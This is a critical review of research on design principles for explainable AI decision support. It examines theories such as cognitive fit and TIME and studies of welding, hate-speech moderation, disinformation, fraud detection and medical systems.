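Iris Vessey published cognitive fit theory in 1991 in response to a long dispute over whether graphs or tables help people more. Vessey's answer was that it depends on the task, because a graph suits someone looking for a trend and a table suits someone who needs an exact figure. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, applies the theory to explainable systems in these steps:

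1. The user has a task, which makes certain mental demands.
2. The system presents the problem in some form, which includes the AI's output and the explanation.
3. From the task and the presentation, the user builds a mental representation of the problem.
4. The user works from that representation to a solution, and its quality is the user's task performance.

If the presentation suits the task, the user can work with it directly. Otherwise the user must first convert the information, which takes effort and may cause mistakes.

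The hypothetical applicant needs to find out what to change. Given only the contributions, the applicant has to work out that the score must fall by more than 0.05, guess how much a smaller debt would lower it, and convert the answer into pounds. A counterfactual gives the answer without these steps. The officer, however, needs to see which inputs counted in order to judge whether the model has missed the applicant's new job, and an attribution shows this directly.

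The requirement to match explanations to tasks follows more closely from cognitive fit theory than most requirements do from the theories cited for them. Its weakness is that researchers need to decide which explanation fits a task before they see the results. If they infer the fit from good performance, no result could count against their claim. Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles found no significant effect of explanation type alone on performance. This is consistent with cognitive fit theory, since Vessey never held that one form is best for every task. But a paper cannot use the theory to justify counterfactuals without specifying the task.

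Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed in the 1980s from research on problem solving, starts from the fact that people can hold only a little in working memory at once. Researchers distinguish three kinds of load, or mental effort. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the information, while the other two kinds depend on how a designer presents it. Extraneous load is effort wasted because of poor presentation, and germane load is effort that goes into learning.

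Some design requirements are easy to derive. If officers have to look up what a bar's colour means, the designer should label the bar. But *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes two opposing remedies for people's difficulty in processing explanations. One is to reduce the quantity of information. The other is a cognitive forcing function, which gives users more to do, such as making them decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation.

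A designer can use cognitive load theory to defend both a principle that reduces users' effort and one that increases it, by saying that the first removes extraneous load and the second adds germane load. Both claims may be right. But unless researchers measure the two kinds of load separately, they can label effort "germane" whenever it helped and "extraneous" whenever it hurt, and the theory will appear to have predicted any result.

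### Actions and cues in an interface

The Theory of Interactive Media Effects (TIME), which Shyam Sundar and colleagues developed in communication research, describes two ways an interface influences people. On the action route, using a feature, for example to filter images or ask a question, changes what users know, think or do. On the cue route, the mere presence of a feature affects how users perceive the system.

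Bunde, Eisenhardt and colleagues, in *Giving DIAnA More TIME* (2023), used TIME to develop principles for medical decision support. They watched six physicians, four still in training, and six patients use DIAnA, an existing system that classifies skin lesions. They used interviews to derive 20 requirements, which they turned into nine principles and connected to concepts from TIME.

Bunde and colleagues support the principle of providing help functions and guided tours by pointing out that such assistance can lead users to judge a system as more credible. This argument relies on the cue route, so it would apply equally to a help button that led to useless advice, as long as nobody had pressed it. To conclude that users will understand the system better, the researchers would need evidence about the action route from people who had used the help.

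The principle that a system should tell users how to interpret its explanations is better supported, though mostly by the interviews. One participant thought the word "heatmap" referred to blood flow and temperature, when the colours marked the parts of the image that had influenced the classification. That is a good reason to add a note, even without TIME. Bunde and colleagues then asked software developers and interface designers whether they could reuse the principles. They left building and testing a system to later research, so nobody yet knows whether the note would have prevented the mistake.

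### When one theory predicts opposite results

Dual-process theories of persuasion draw a similar distinction between two ways readers process information. According to the IS Theory's *Elaboration likelihood model* entry, people on the central route consider information carefully and reach an informed judgement, while people on the peripheral route respond to cues such as a speaker's confidence or a professional-looking chart. The route they take depends largely on whether they have the motivation and ability to think the matter through.

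People can process an explanation by either route. Suppose the bank's model gives a wrong score, and the explanation cites missed payments that do not appear in the applicant's file. An officer on the central route checks the explanation against the file, finds the discrepancy and overrules the score. An officer on the peripheral route notices that the system has given reasons, takes this as a sign of competence and approves the refusal. Mueller and colleagues also warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. More explanatory material may then increase their trust without increasing their understanding.

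A hypothetical example shows why this makes the theory hard to use as a justification. Without explanations, 40 of 100 officers accept the wrong score. If everyone scrutinises the explanation, acceptance might fall to 20, and if everyone treats it as a cue, it might rise to 60. If half the officers do each, 10 of the 50 who scrutinise it and 30 of the 50 who treat it as a cue accept the score. The total is still 40, so the average shows no effect even though the explanation changed many decisions.

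Researchers could cite dual-process theory to explain any of these results, so to test it they have to state in advance who will take which route. For example, they might predict that seeing explanations will make officers with two minutes per application accept more wrong scores, and officers with twenty minutes accept fewer. They would also need to vary the quality of the explanations, because a bad explanation should lose its influence on the central route but persuade nearly as well as a good one on the peripheral route.

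### From a citation to a test

Designers can cite Grice to justify short explanations or a study of a music recommender to justify complete ones, so either citation is weak evidence for the design they chose. Mueller and colleagues complain that many developers assert what makes a good explanation, such as simplicity, and then build software that implements the assertion, without providing evidence that the assertion was justified or that the software helps anyone.

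Recent design research is more careful about its sources but still has this gap. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, base their requirements on principles that recur in philosophy, psychology, communication and education research, including Miller's contrasts and Grice's maxims. They also interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts. They chose their theoretical sources for relevance, and stopped adding sources on a principle once further ones agreed with it. This is a sensible way to find ideas that many theorists share, but it could easily miss evidence against them like Ahn and Alikhani's.

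Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tests the steps in the argument for contrastive explanations. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so one can calculate exactly which reasons a foil removes. Winikoff expected that contrastive explanations would be shorter, that shorter explanations would take less mental effort, and that people would therefore prefer them and benefit from them.

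A contrastive explanation can be much shorter than a full one. In an example about fetching coffee, the full explanation of why the agent took its own staff card had six parts, while the contrastive explanation of why it took that card instead of a colleague's had two. Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew once full explanations exceeded about ten parts.

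The evidence only partly supported the later steps. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones, but not significantly more than those who received none. In two scenarios, people given a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

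Winikoff suggests that the choice of foil may account for some of the mixed preferences. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing. Participants may never have considered throwing it, and the comparison did not mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff advises making sure the foil matches what the user expected, for instance by letting the user specify it. The bank could let applicants choose on a web page whether to ask why it did not accept them, why it did not offer a smaller loan, or why it refused them this year after lending to them last year.

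## A general design theory for explainable intelligent systems

Before 2022, researchers usually wrote design principles for explainable systems with a single task in mind, such as detecting hate speech, spotting fraud or valuing houses. Herm, Steinbach and colleagues (2022), in *A nascent design theory for explainable intelligent systems*, tried to write a theory for any domain. They limited it to systems that people use at work and addressed both developers, who build and check the models, and end-users, who are skilled in their own field, such as welding or lending, but know little about machine learning.

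The theory aims to get more people to accept these systems, which is different from helping them make good decisions. Herm and colleagues expect end-users who understand a recommendation to make sound decisions, but they did not test this.

The design theory uses Miller's account of explanation as its kernel theory, which gives a reason to include social and emotional matters alongside technical ones. Its individual requirements, principles and features come from a literature review, which experts were then asked to correct.

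### From 1,426 search results to ten features

The review began with 1,426 search results from databases in economics, computer science and information systems. Screening by title, keywords and abstract reduced these to 114. Herm's dissertation, *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (2023), which includes the paper, details the later steps in its appendices and diagrams. Reading the full texts left 55 publications, and following citations forwards and backwards added 31, for a total of 86.

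The researchers started with 20 broad publications and extracted 32 possible principles and 201 possible features. After they had analysed all 86 publications and merged similar items, 16 principles and 62 features remained. They then kept only the items that at least four publications mentioned and merged some of these, which left four principles and eleven features.

Counting mentions is a reasonable way to find out which features researchers consider important, but it does not show that those features work, because a paper that only recommends a feature counts as much as one that tested it. Counting also puts new ideas at a disadvantage, since few people have written about them yet. Local explanations appeared in 47 of the 86 publications and global explanations in 40, but hypothetical scenarios, the theory's closest equivalent to counterfactuals, appeared in only seven.

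Two pilot interviews and eleven main interviews followed, all with German-speaking experts. Of the eleven main interviewees, six were researchers and five were practitioners, while five classed themselves as end-users and six as developers. Herm and colleagues required every expert to have theoretical and practical knowledge of AI and XAI, so even the end-users had worked with AI for 2.4 years on average. The interviewers presented the draft theory, asked what the experts would add, change or replace, and had them rate the relevance of each element from 1 (very unimportant) to 7 (very important). An element counted as relevant to a group if the group's median rating was at least 5 (slightly important).

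In a second cycle, the researchers revised the theory and presented it to four developers and four end-users working on an industrial maintenance project. Two of the eight saw it in a pre-test. The table shows the theory's final structure with the median ratings from the first cycle. The experts did not rate the meta-requirements.

| Level | Element | End-users' rating | Developers' rating | Serves |
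|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-requirement | Increase system transparency | – | – | Both |
| Meta-requirement | Increase user trust | – | – | Both |
| Meta-requirement | Increase system accessibility | – | – | Both |
| Requirement | Make the system's decisions intelligible | 6.0 | 7.0 | Both |
| Requirement | Support people's own decision-making | 6.5 | 6.5 | Both |
| Requirement | Increase user motivation | 5.0 | 5.0 | Both |
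| Requirement | Reduce cognitive effort | 5.5 | 5.0 | Both |
| Principle 1 | Global explanations | 3.5 | 6.5 | Developers |
| Principle 2 | Local explanations | 7.0 | 7.0 | Both |
| Principle 3 | Personalised interface | 4.0 | 6.0 | Both |
| Principle 4 | Psychological and emotional factors | 5.0 | 5.0 | Both |
| Feature (principle 1) | Technical information about the model | 5.0 | 6.0 | Developers |
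| Feature (principle 1) | Performance metrics | 6.0 | 7.0 | Both |
| Feature (principle 2) | Input information | 6.0 | 7.0 | Both |
| Feature (principle 2) | Archive of past decisions | 7.0 | 4.0 | End-users |
| Feature (principle 2) | Associative information, such as process diagrams and glossaries | 6.0 | 5.0 | Both |
| Feature (principle 2) | Decision alternatives | 7.0 | 5.5 | Both |
| Feature (principle 2) | Hypothetical scenarios | 7.0 | 3.5 | End-users |
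| Feature (principles 3 and 4) | Visualisation techniques, with an explanation of how to read them | 6.0 | 5.0 | Both |
| Feature (principle 3) | Different levels of detail and easy navigation | 4.5 | 6.0 | Developers |
| Feature (principle 3) | Grouped and prioritised explanations | 4.0 | 6.0 | Developers |

The last column does not always follow from the ratings. End-users gave technical information a 5, enough to qualify, but the researchers reserved it for developers because other studies had found that these details overwhelm end-users. They assigned the personalised interface to end-users despite a rating of only 4, because the literature suggested that it would motivate them and save them effort. In the second cycle, end-users agreed that it was important.

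Each of these decisions is defensible, but Herm and colleagues give no rule for when a published study outweighs an expert's rating, so another team with the same material could have divided the features differently. Their account is also not quite consistent, because in the discussion they describe associative information and visualisation techniques as features that only end-users prefer, although developers had rated both 5. The table follows the ratings and the later changes, and agrees with their summary that the two groups share three of the four principles and half of the features.

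The ratings for hypothetical scenarios may also reflect the wording more than what developers need. Developers gave the feature a median rating of 3.5, but in the second cycle a lead developer said that local explanations are useful for "manipulating data and seeing how the model's outputs change", which describes a hypothetical scenario.

### What a developer would have to build

Herm and colleagues wrote each principle using the schema from Gregor and colleagues. For local explanations, the aim is for end-users and developers to understand why the system made a particular recommendation, the context is any use of the system, and the stated mechanism is that both groups comprehend the system's reasoning.

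This repeats the aim in other words, so developers have to work out what to build from the list of features. Even the list doesn't specify which type of explanation to use, because a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and three similar cases would all satisfy the principle. Everyone interviewed in the second cycle stressed that adequate explanations were important, but no one could specify what an adequate explanation required. The researchers conclude that the field still needs guidelines for choosing a type of explanation to suit the context.

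The fourth principle, which is vaguer still, requires a system to address users' emotions, beliefs and expectations. Its only feature is the visualisation techniques, which also belong to the personalised interface. The researchers reason that someone under stress, with little time to decide, can switch to a display that suits them. They add that users should be able to check a chart against a written explanation and should receive training beforehand. This advice is sensible, but the fourth principle would be hard to test separately from the third because a developer would build much the same thing for both.

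The theory is more useful as a checklist. According to Herm and colleagues, only four of the ten features had appeared in the earlier design theories they compared, most of which covered only local explanations. The other six came from neighbouring fields such as human-computer interaction. A team planning to show only an attribution chart would see from the list that users may also want the input data, past cases and the model's error rate. End-users in the study asked for measures of the model's quality, but they were not interested in how the model worked and trusted the developers to have chosen a suitable one.

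### Why the experts rejected a human-like style

After the first cycle, the researchers dropped the eleventh feature, human-like content and design, including emojis and chatbots. Ten of the 86 publications had supported it, mainly as a way to make people more willing to adopt an unfamiliar system. The researchers kept the archive, the decision alternatives and the hypothetical scenarios, though only seven publications supported each.

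The experts disliked the human-like style. End-users gave it a median rating of 2.0 and developers 1.5, the lowest ratings in the study. One interviewee, a head of digitalisation, said that users were accustomed to receiving abstract information from different systems and did not need "these anthropomorphic stories". Herm and colleagues concluded that the style adds unwanted complexity for people who already work with abstract information. They say it might suit people with no technical skills, such as those using an assistant at home. They also report finding no evidence for the feature when people tried the finished system, but that trial could hardly have produced any because they had already left the feature out.

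This part of the theory is outdated, or at least needs a narrower reading, because the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the feature combines decoration, such as emojis, with conversation. An emoji beside a risk score gives a loan officer no new information, but the chatbot that Xuan and colleagues tested helped people answer more questions correctly by pointing out what a feature attribution left out. The experts' ratings are therefore a fair reason to leave out the emojis but weak evidence against letting users ask questions.

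### The pipe-welding system

Herm and colleagues then built a system according to the theory, as part of a project by ROBOUR Automation and SKZ, the German Plastics Centre. The project concerns plastic pipes that carry fresh water or wastewater underground. A poor weld can cause a pipe to leak and contaminate the soil.

The machine makes the weld by melting the ends of two pieces of plastic with a heating element and pressing them together. A sensor in the heating element measures how much heat flows into one of the pieces. Other sensors record the temperature, the position of each piece and the force pressing it against the element. They take readings five times a second.

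Engineers can measure a weld's strength by bending it until it breaks. They divide this strength by that of the unwelded material to get the weld factor. If the raw plastic withstands 100 units of stress and the welded piece only 64, the weld factor is 0.64. A weld factor below 0.7 indicates insufficient welding. Because the test destroys the weld, predicting the result from the sensor data is useful.

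A small neural network, with five hidden layers and roughly 4,300 parameters, makes this prediction from 18 numbers that summarise the readings from one weld. According to the system's own screens, which Herm reproduces, its accuracy is 92.19%, or about one error in every 13 welds.

Rudin recommends trying an interpretable model first on data like this 18-column table. Herm and colleagues cite Rudin's argument and justify the network on the grounds that it can outperform human experts. That comparison does not show whether an interpretable model would have predicted the weld factor equally well.

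The system has five dashboards:

| Dashboard | Contents | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor data, the prediction and a local explanation, with a hypothetical scenario and a button that shows decision alternatives | Input information, visualisation techniques, hypothetical scenarios, decision alternatives |
| 2 | Descriptions of the sensors, the welding process and the data processing | Associative information |
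| 3 | The network's structure and training, with its accuracy and other measures | Technical information, performance metrics |
| 4 | Global explanations of the network | Visualisation techniques |
| 5 | Past decisions with their sensor data | Archive of past decisions |

The remaining two features concern the layout. Dividing the material among dashboards provides the levels of detail and the navigation, and drop-down menus on the first and fourth dashboards let users group and prioritise explanations. The researchers split the system into dashboards after one developer and one end-user found in a pre-test that this reduced the mental load.

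An engineer who receives a prediction of 0.64 would start on the first dashboard, look at the readings and the explanation, and click the button to see the alternatives. If a measurement is unfamiliar, the engineer can look it up on the second dashboard. The fifth shows earlier welds for comparison.

A developer who wants to know how the network behaves in general would open the fourth dashboard, which includes a SHAP summary plot. The plot combines local explanations of many predictions into a global one. Each dot represents one input for one weld. The dot's horizontal position shows that input's contribution to the prediction, and its colour shows whether the input's value was high (red) or low. If the red dots for heating temperature all lay on the right, the developer would learn that high temperatures tend to raise the predicted strength.

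The prototype does not strictly separate the user groups. The end-users' menu includes the third dashboard, where they can open technical information that the theory reserves for developers on the same page as the metrics they asked for. The first dashboard also gives them menus for grouping explanations, another feature the theory assigns only to developers. Either these features are harmless to end-users or the assignments need revising, and the evaluation did not examine which.

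### How the experts judged the result

The people from the maintenance project used the system and commented freely on it. Most of the comments were favourable. One developer said it had all the functions needed for the work, while another wanted more information about how the data had been gathered and prepared. A process engineer found the dashboard complex at first and suggested a short introduction for new users.

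The engineer's reaction surprised the researchers, who had worked hard to keep the system easy to use. They recommend training, which may well help, but the need for it means that the prototype did not fully meet the requirement to reduce cognitive effort when people first used it. In the interviews, neither group had seen much need for features that motivate users or save them effort. The trial was also useful because that need became apparent only when people tried a system.

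Participants also anonymously rated the principles on the five reusability criteria from Iivari and colleagues, answering 15 questions on a five-point scale. The results were positive overall. One developer said the theory "seems complete", and Herm and colleagues declared it ready to use.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Herm reports that six people answered the questionnaire. If these were the three developers and three end-users from the main interviews, each group's median is just the middle person's answer. All six belonged to the project the researchers had built the system for, and they gave their ratings after using it. A designer elsewhere would have only the written principles and might find them much harder to apply.

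Some of the raters were also poorly qualified to judge the principles. A process engineer can tell whether a dashboard is helpful, but is less able to judge whether a principle gives developers enough guidance. Two of the four questions about effectiveness are about whether the principles would make the respondent more productive or more effective in *using* an explainable system, so someone who liked the dashboards could answer yes without having thought about the principles.

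Herm and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their experts had experience with AI and were between their late twenties and mid-forties, so novices and older employees might respond differently. The researchers tested the theory in only one setting, without time pressure. They classify the evaluation as naturalistic, but the screens describe small blocks of two plastics that experimenters had welded at various temperatures and heating times, so the engineers were apparently not deciding whether a pipe could go into the ground.

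The researchers also didn't test the 15 possible combinations of the four principles, so the engineers might have been just as satisfied with only the sensor data, the prediction and the archive.

The most serious gap is that nobody tested whether people who received the explanations understood more or made better decisions than people who did not. The welding project's bending tests supply the correct answers needed for such a comparison. Suppose that engineers judge 100 stored welds and the network is wrong about eight. An engineer who always follows the network gets 92 right. If those who see only the predictions average 93 and those who also see the explanations average 96, the explanations have helped people catch the network's mistakes. If the second group averages 90, the explanations have made their judgments worse, even if the engineers liked them.

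### Transparency does not simply produce trust

Two of the theory's three meta-requirements are to increase transparency and to increase trust. Herm and colleagues point out that empirical studies, including one by members of their own group, found no significant direct effect of a system's transparency on how much people trust it.

For a study included in Herm's dissertation, the group surveyed specialists about an AI system for industrial maintenance and fitted the answers to a standard model of why people accept new technology. Acceptance depended mainly on how well people expected the system to perform. Transparency and trust had significant but only indirect effects. Adding explanations may therefore not win over a company's reluctant staff, particularly if those staff doubt the predictions.

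For this reason the theory treats trust as a separate goal. One way to build trust, the researchers suggest, is to involve people during development so that they come to see the system as competent for their work. It is less clear that designers should always try to increase trust. When the network is wrong about one weld in 13, engineers need to trust it enough to use it but still watch for its mistakes.

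Herm and colleagues also report from their interviews that people who know more about AI tend to have more reservations about it, because they know what can go wrong in training a model. Their background figures do not support this. Developers and end-users had the same median trust in AI in each cycle, 4 out of 5 in the first and 3 out of 5 in the second. In the second cycle, developers' acceptance of AI was much higher than end-users', at 5 compared with 2. With so few participants, neither the interviews nor the figures can establish whether the claim is true.

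### Later work on the theory

Herm later described the theory as a starting point that researchers and practitioners must adapt to each domain and extend to other kinds of users. Researchers would need long field studies to find out whether the theory works beyond the welding system.

In another study in the dissertation, prospective doctors classified chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 with the help of several types of explanation. Local explanations required the least mental effort and were associated with the best performance. This supports the decision to give end-users local explanations and reserve global ones for developers, though Herm warns that people may rely too heavily on explanations that are easy to understand. The case for giving developers global explanations is weaker, because Herm and colleagues had found that these can overwhelm developers too, and not all developers have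 a background in data science.

Herm also suggested that future systems be interactive and let users give feedback to improve the systems' decisions. Janiesch, who co-developed the theory, has since worked on interactive systems with other colleagues. *Interactive Explainable Intelligent Systems* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) sets out requirements and principles for them and presents a prototype.

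## Principles developed for particular tasks

Herm and colleagues wrote their theory for any workplace, so they left developers to choose the type of explanation. A team that designs for a single task can make that choice itself, because it knows who will read the explanation, what the input looks like and what the reader may do next. It can also test its design with people who do the work. Researchers have written such principles for moderating hate speech, flagging disinformation, investigating fraud and diagnosing disease, but the strength of their tests varies widely.

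### A screen for hate-speech moderators

In *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (*Information Systems Frontiers*, 2022), Meske and Bunde designed an interface for social media moderators, who have to decide whether a post is hate speech and what to do about its author.

One paper began with three general requirements from earlier research on decision support: give good advice, reduce the user's effort, and leave the user free to choose how to decide. It adapted these into five requirements for moderators, from which it derived four principles and ten features.

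| The system should provide | So that moderators can | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by transfer learning | Decide with the help of good advice | The verdict; the model's confidence in it |
| Explanations | Interpret and check the advice | Highlighted words |
| Information about the case | See the case as a whole | The author's history of hate speech; earlier actions against the author; an overview of all cases |
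| Ways to act | Apply their own social and cultural knowledge | A choice of actions; a message to the author; reclassification; navigation |

Transfer learning means adapting a model already trained on general text, which takes far fewer labelled examples than training one from scratch. This was a sensible choice for hate speech, where labelled data can be hard to get. But moderators can't see how developers trained a model, and a principle that names a technique will go out of date when the technique does. The principle about ways to act should last longer. It lets moderators overrule the model, and the corrected cases can become training data.

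Meske and Bunde adapted their model using about 3,150 labelled texts and tested it on 790 others. It classified 86% of these correctly, but missed 79 of the 219 hateful texts (36%) and wrongly flagged 28 of the 571 harmless ones (5%). The article's main text swaps these two kinds of error, but the detailed figures in its appendix show which is which. A moderator who always accepted the model's "no hate speech" verdict would therefore leave more than a third of such hateful posts online.

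In the first design cycle, Meske and Bunde interviewed 11 people with experience as moderators, aged 19 to 31 and from a university environment, and showed them static screens. The screens highlighted the influential words, listed their weights in a bar chart and included a word cloud. The interviewees found some of these explanations redundant, so Meske and Bunde kept only the highlighting. They also replaced a "confidence barometer" with a plain verdict and a percentage, because one moderator complained that the result was unclear. They removed the "legal actions" option after another asked what exactly it would trigger. Moderators also asked to see earlier actions against the author and to contact the author directly.

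For the second cycle, 190 people with moderating experience tried an interactive version online. On a five-point scale, they rated it an average of 3.99 for ease of use, 3.97 for usefulness and 4.03 for their intention to use it. Meske and Bunde call this an experiment, but everyone saw the same version, so the ratings do not show which features people liked or whether a simpler screen would have done as well. The written comments were more informative. Several participants had trouble keeping track of the cases, so the researchers added a start page listing them all.

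### What the highlighted words changed

In the third cycle, Meske and Bunde tested the explanations with 360 people who had moderating experience. Half used a web-based prototype that highlighted words as explanations, and half used one without highlighting. Participants looked at several example cases and then rated the system from 1 to 5.

| What participants rated | Mean without highlights | Mean with highlights | Effect size r | Pairs favouring highlights |
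|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive effort (lower is better) | 3.56 | 2.51 | 0.57 | 83% |
| Informativeness | 3.25 | 3.89 | 0.39 | 72% |
| Mental model | 3.61 | 3.92 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.39 | 3.94 | 0.36 | 71% |

All four differences are statistically significant. The effect size r is the test statistic z divided by the square root of the number of participants, which for effort is 10.83 / √360 = 0.57. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The last column follows from the same test and is easier to understand. If each person who saw the highlights is paired with each person who did not, it shows the share of pairs in which the person who saw them gave the better rating, counting ties as half.

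These results all reflect perceptions, including the result for mental models. Participants rated their own "overall understanding of the processes involved", such as detecting hate speech and taking action, and did not have to predict what the system would do. Someone could honestly give a high rating without knowing why the model had flagged a particular post.

The large drop in perceived effort is also ambiguous. Highlighting may help moderators find the offensive part of a post, or it may lead them to read less of it. If someone quotes a slur to condemn it, a highlight on the slur could make a wrong verdict look obvious. Meske and Bunde had 790 texts with known answers, so they could have counted how many of the 79 hateful texts missed by the model were caught by moderators with and without the highlights. They leave the effect on task performance to later research.

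It is also unclear whether Meske and Bunde randomly assigned participants to the two versions. They describe the two conditions as two experiments and excluded anyone who had taken part in one from the other. If they recruited the groups separately, differences between the participants could account for part of the difference in results. The comparison also tests only the principle about explanations. Both groups saw the author's history and the possible actions, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether those help.

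### A similar explanation for readers

*Explainable AI for online disinformation detection* (Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results with a fairly similar design. The system puts a warning above comments it classifies as disinformation in an online discussion. Its users are ordinary readers, who may suspect political bias or censorship.

The researchers reviewed 57 publications and derived nine guidelines. Some concern the process, such as repeatedly testing and improving the design. Others concern the design itself: keeping the platform's familiar interface unchanged, highlighting important words, adding a confidence score, and showing a written explanation when the user clicks for it.

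They then showed nine mock-ups to eight people. All eight preferred the longer of two written explanations and wanted to see which passages had led to the warning. Seven preferred a confidence score in per cent to the labels "low", "medium" and "high", if the system showed a score at all. But the score was easy to misread. One participant objected that no post would ever be "100% compliant", apparently taking the percentage as a grade for the comment rather than the system's confidence in its classification.

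For the main experiment, Bezzaoui and colleagues randomly assigned 344 people to three versions of the system. Everyone saw a discussion about new vaccination technologies with six comments, two of which carried a warning. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7, with these medians:

| Rating | Warning only | With explanation | With explanation and confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
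| Usability | 5.40 | 5.60 | 5.40 |
| Trust | 5.17 | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Agreement with the classifications | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The explanations did not significantly improve perceived understandability or usability, and they clearly reduced agreement. Their effect on trust is less certain. The article's text describes the drop in trust from 5.17 to 4.58 as significant, but its table gives a non-significant p-value of 0.14. The table is probably wrong, because the reported test statistic of 2.71 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 after correction for three comparisons. However, the drop narrowly missed significance in a second analysis that controlled for age, gender and other characteristics.

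Agreement is the measure closest to a decision, but it does not measure accuracy. The explanations made readers less willing to accept the warnings, which was harmful if the warnings were correct and helpful if they were wrong. Bezzaoui and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations may have prompted readers to examine the classifications more critically. To find out whether this scrutiny helps, researchers would have to mix correct and incorrect warnings and see whether readers can tell them apart.

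After the experiment, the researchers revised their guidelines, reducing them to seven. They now advise designers to simplify explanations, because too much detail may have overloaded people. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not measure mental effort or compare a short explanation with a long one. The eight people in the first cycle had also all preferred the long one.

Another guideline recommends adapting explanations to users' age. Older participants rated the system lower, and their trust ratings were 0.016 points lower per year of age, or about half a point between people 30 years apart. But the analysis did not test whether the explanations worked less well for older people, so the lower ratings may have had nothing to do with the explanations.

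Several differences between the two studies could explain why highlighted words were associated with higher trust among moderators and explanations with lower trust among readers. The moderators saw the highlights immediately, while the readers had to click "Read more", and some may not have done so. The readers also got a written argument about a contested subject, which might have prompted those with firm views on vaccines to disagree. And moderators expect to judge other people's posts, while readers may resent a machine that does so. The studies can't show which of these differences mattered, but they do show that "highlight the words behind the classification" is an incomplete principle unless it also specifies the user and the setting.

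### Fraud detection and tests without users

Fraud investigators resemble moderators in that they review cases a model has flagged. Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica, in *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* (2021), worked with experts at a European bank. In earlier research they had identified 13 tasks that investigators perform, such as comparing suspicious transactions. They grouped these into seven requirements and matched them with eight features of existing explanation methods. The result was five principles, which call for a system to show:

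- how confident the model is, and what kinds of case deceive it
- similar and dissimilar cases
- which inputs matter most to the model in general
- the rules behind its predictions, in language that investigators understand
- which inputs affected a particular transaction, and how it relates to other transactions

The bank's experts found the terms in an early draft ambiguous, so the researchers rewrote the principles using the schema from Gregor and colleagues. They then interviewed three fraud experts for an hour each. The experts found the new version clear and close to their own way of working. One imagined using the influential inputs to filter out simple cases and keeping the other explanations for difficult ones. The experts judged only the written principles, since they had no working system to try.

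Cirqueira and colleagues also ran a test without human participants. They trained a model using a dataset of 7,653 transactions by ten of the bank's customers, of which 3,269 were suspicious. Each transaction had six inputs, including the amount, the device and the receiver's location. They then checked whether the inputs that an explanation ranked highest drove the prediction.

The check changes the inputs one after another until the prediction flips. Suppose an explanation ranks the receiver's location first and the amount second. If changing these two is enough to turn "fraud" into "legitimate", while changing inputs in random order takes four changes on average, the top-ranked inputs matter to the model's prediction. Changing inputs in ranked order took fewer changes than random order in six of eight customer cases. This was true both of rankings for the individual transaction and of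 the general ranking for the whole model, so the count doesn't favor either.

This result is a measurement of fidelity. Cirqueira and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how confident users would be in the explanations, which does not follow, because investigators cannot see how many changes it takes to flip a prediction and might well feel confident about an explanation that does badly on this test.

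In *Designing Explainable AI*, Burger, Näscher and colleagues (2026) built and evaluated a fraud detection dashboard with a leading German public transport operator. They trained the dashboard's model on 1.7 million transactions from two years. In Germany's largest ticketing system, about 7% of transactions involve fraudulent or unpaid tickets.

The system achieved high accuracy and precision on test data. The results for the dashboard are experts' perceptions that it increases trust and transparency and keeps the necessary human oversight.

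When fraud is this rare, a system can have high accuracy and precision and still miss much of it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transactions, 70 are fraudulent. A system that flags 40 transactions, 38 of them fraudulent, has a precision of 95% and an accuracy of 96.6%, but it misses 32 of the 70 frauds. An inspector using such a dashboard can usually believe a warning but should not assume that a transaction without one is legitimate. Explanations attached only to the warnings would not show how many frauds the system misses.

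### Medical systems, designers and radiologists

Bunde and colleagues derived 20 requirements for the skin-lesion system DIAnA from interviews with its two user groups, physicians and patients. Thirteen requirements apply to both groups, five only to physicians and two only to patients. Physicians wanted to know how often the AI is wrong, to identify each patient without confusion, and to see how a lesion had changed over the years. The requirements for patients alone concern who processes their data and what they should do after receiving a result.

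Six of the nine principles would suit any medical software, since they deal with matters such as navigation, customisation and communication between doctors. The other three call for performance figures and a probability for each classification, information about how the system handles personal data, and guidance on how to read the explanations. The principles are a useful reminder that users' difficulties with an AI system don't all come from the AI. One physician, for example, couldn't tell which buttons belonged to which result, a problem that a better explanation of the model would not have solved.

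Four software developers suggested small changes to the wording of the DIAnA principles, and 66 user interface designers then completed a survey. Of the designers, 77% said they would adopt the principles and 82% said they would recommend them to a colleague for a suitable project. Their average ratings were more moderate, ranging from 4.5 out of 7 for the importance of the problem to 5.2 for guidance and effectiveness.

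Meske and Bunde had asked 80 software developers similar questions about the hate-speech principles, and 66 (83%) said they would use them in a project. DIAnA's figure was only slightly lower, at 77%, although nobody had built a system from its principles, while the hate-speech principles had gone through three prototypes and a comparison with 360 people. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the respondents and materials differed. Still, the developers and designers seem to have judged mainly whether the principles sounded sensible, not whether patients or physicians would understand the system.

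In *Bringing Machine Learning Systems into Clinical Practice*, Pumplun, Peters and colleagues (2023) based their design principles on research about explanations and usability and on a survey of 57 physicians. They refined the principles in walk-throughs with six radiologists. In a final experiment, 45 radiologists perceived their system as more explainable and less cognitively demanding than one without explanations.

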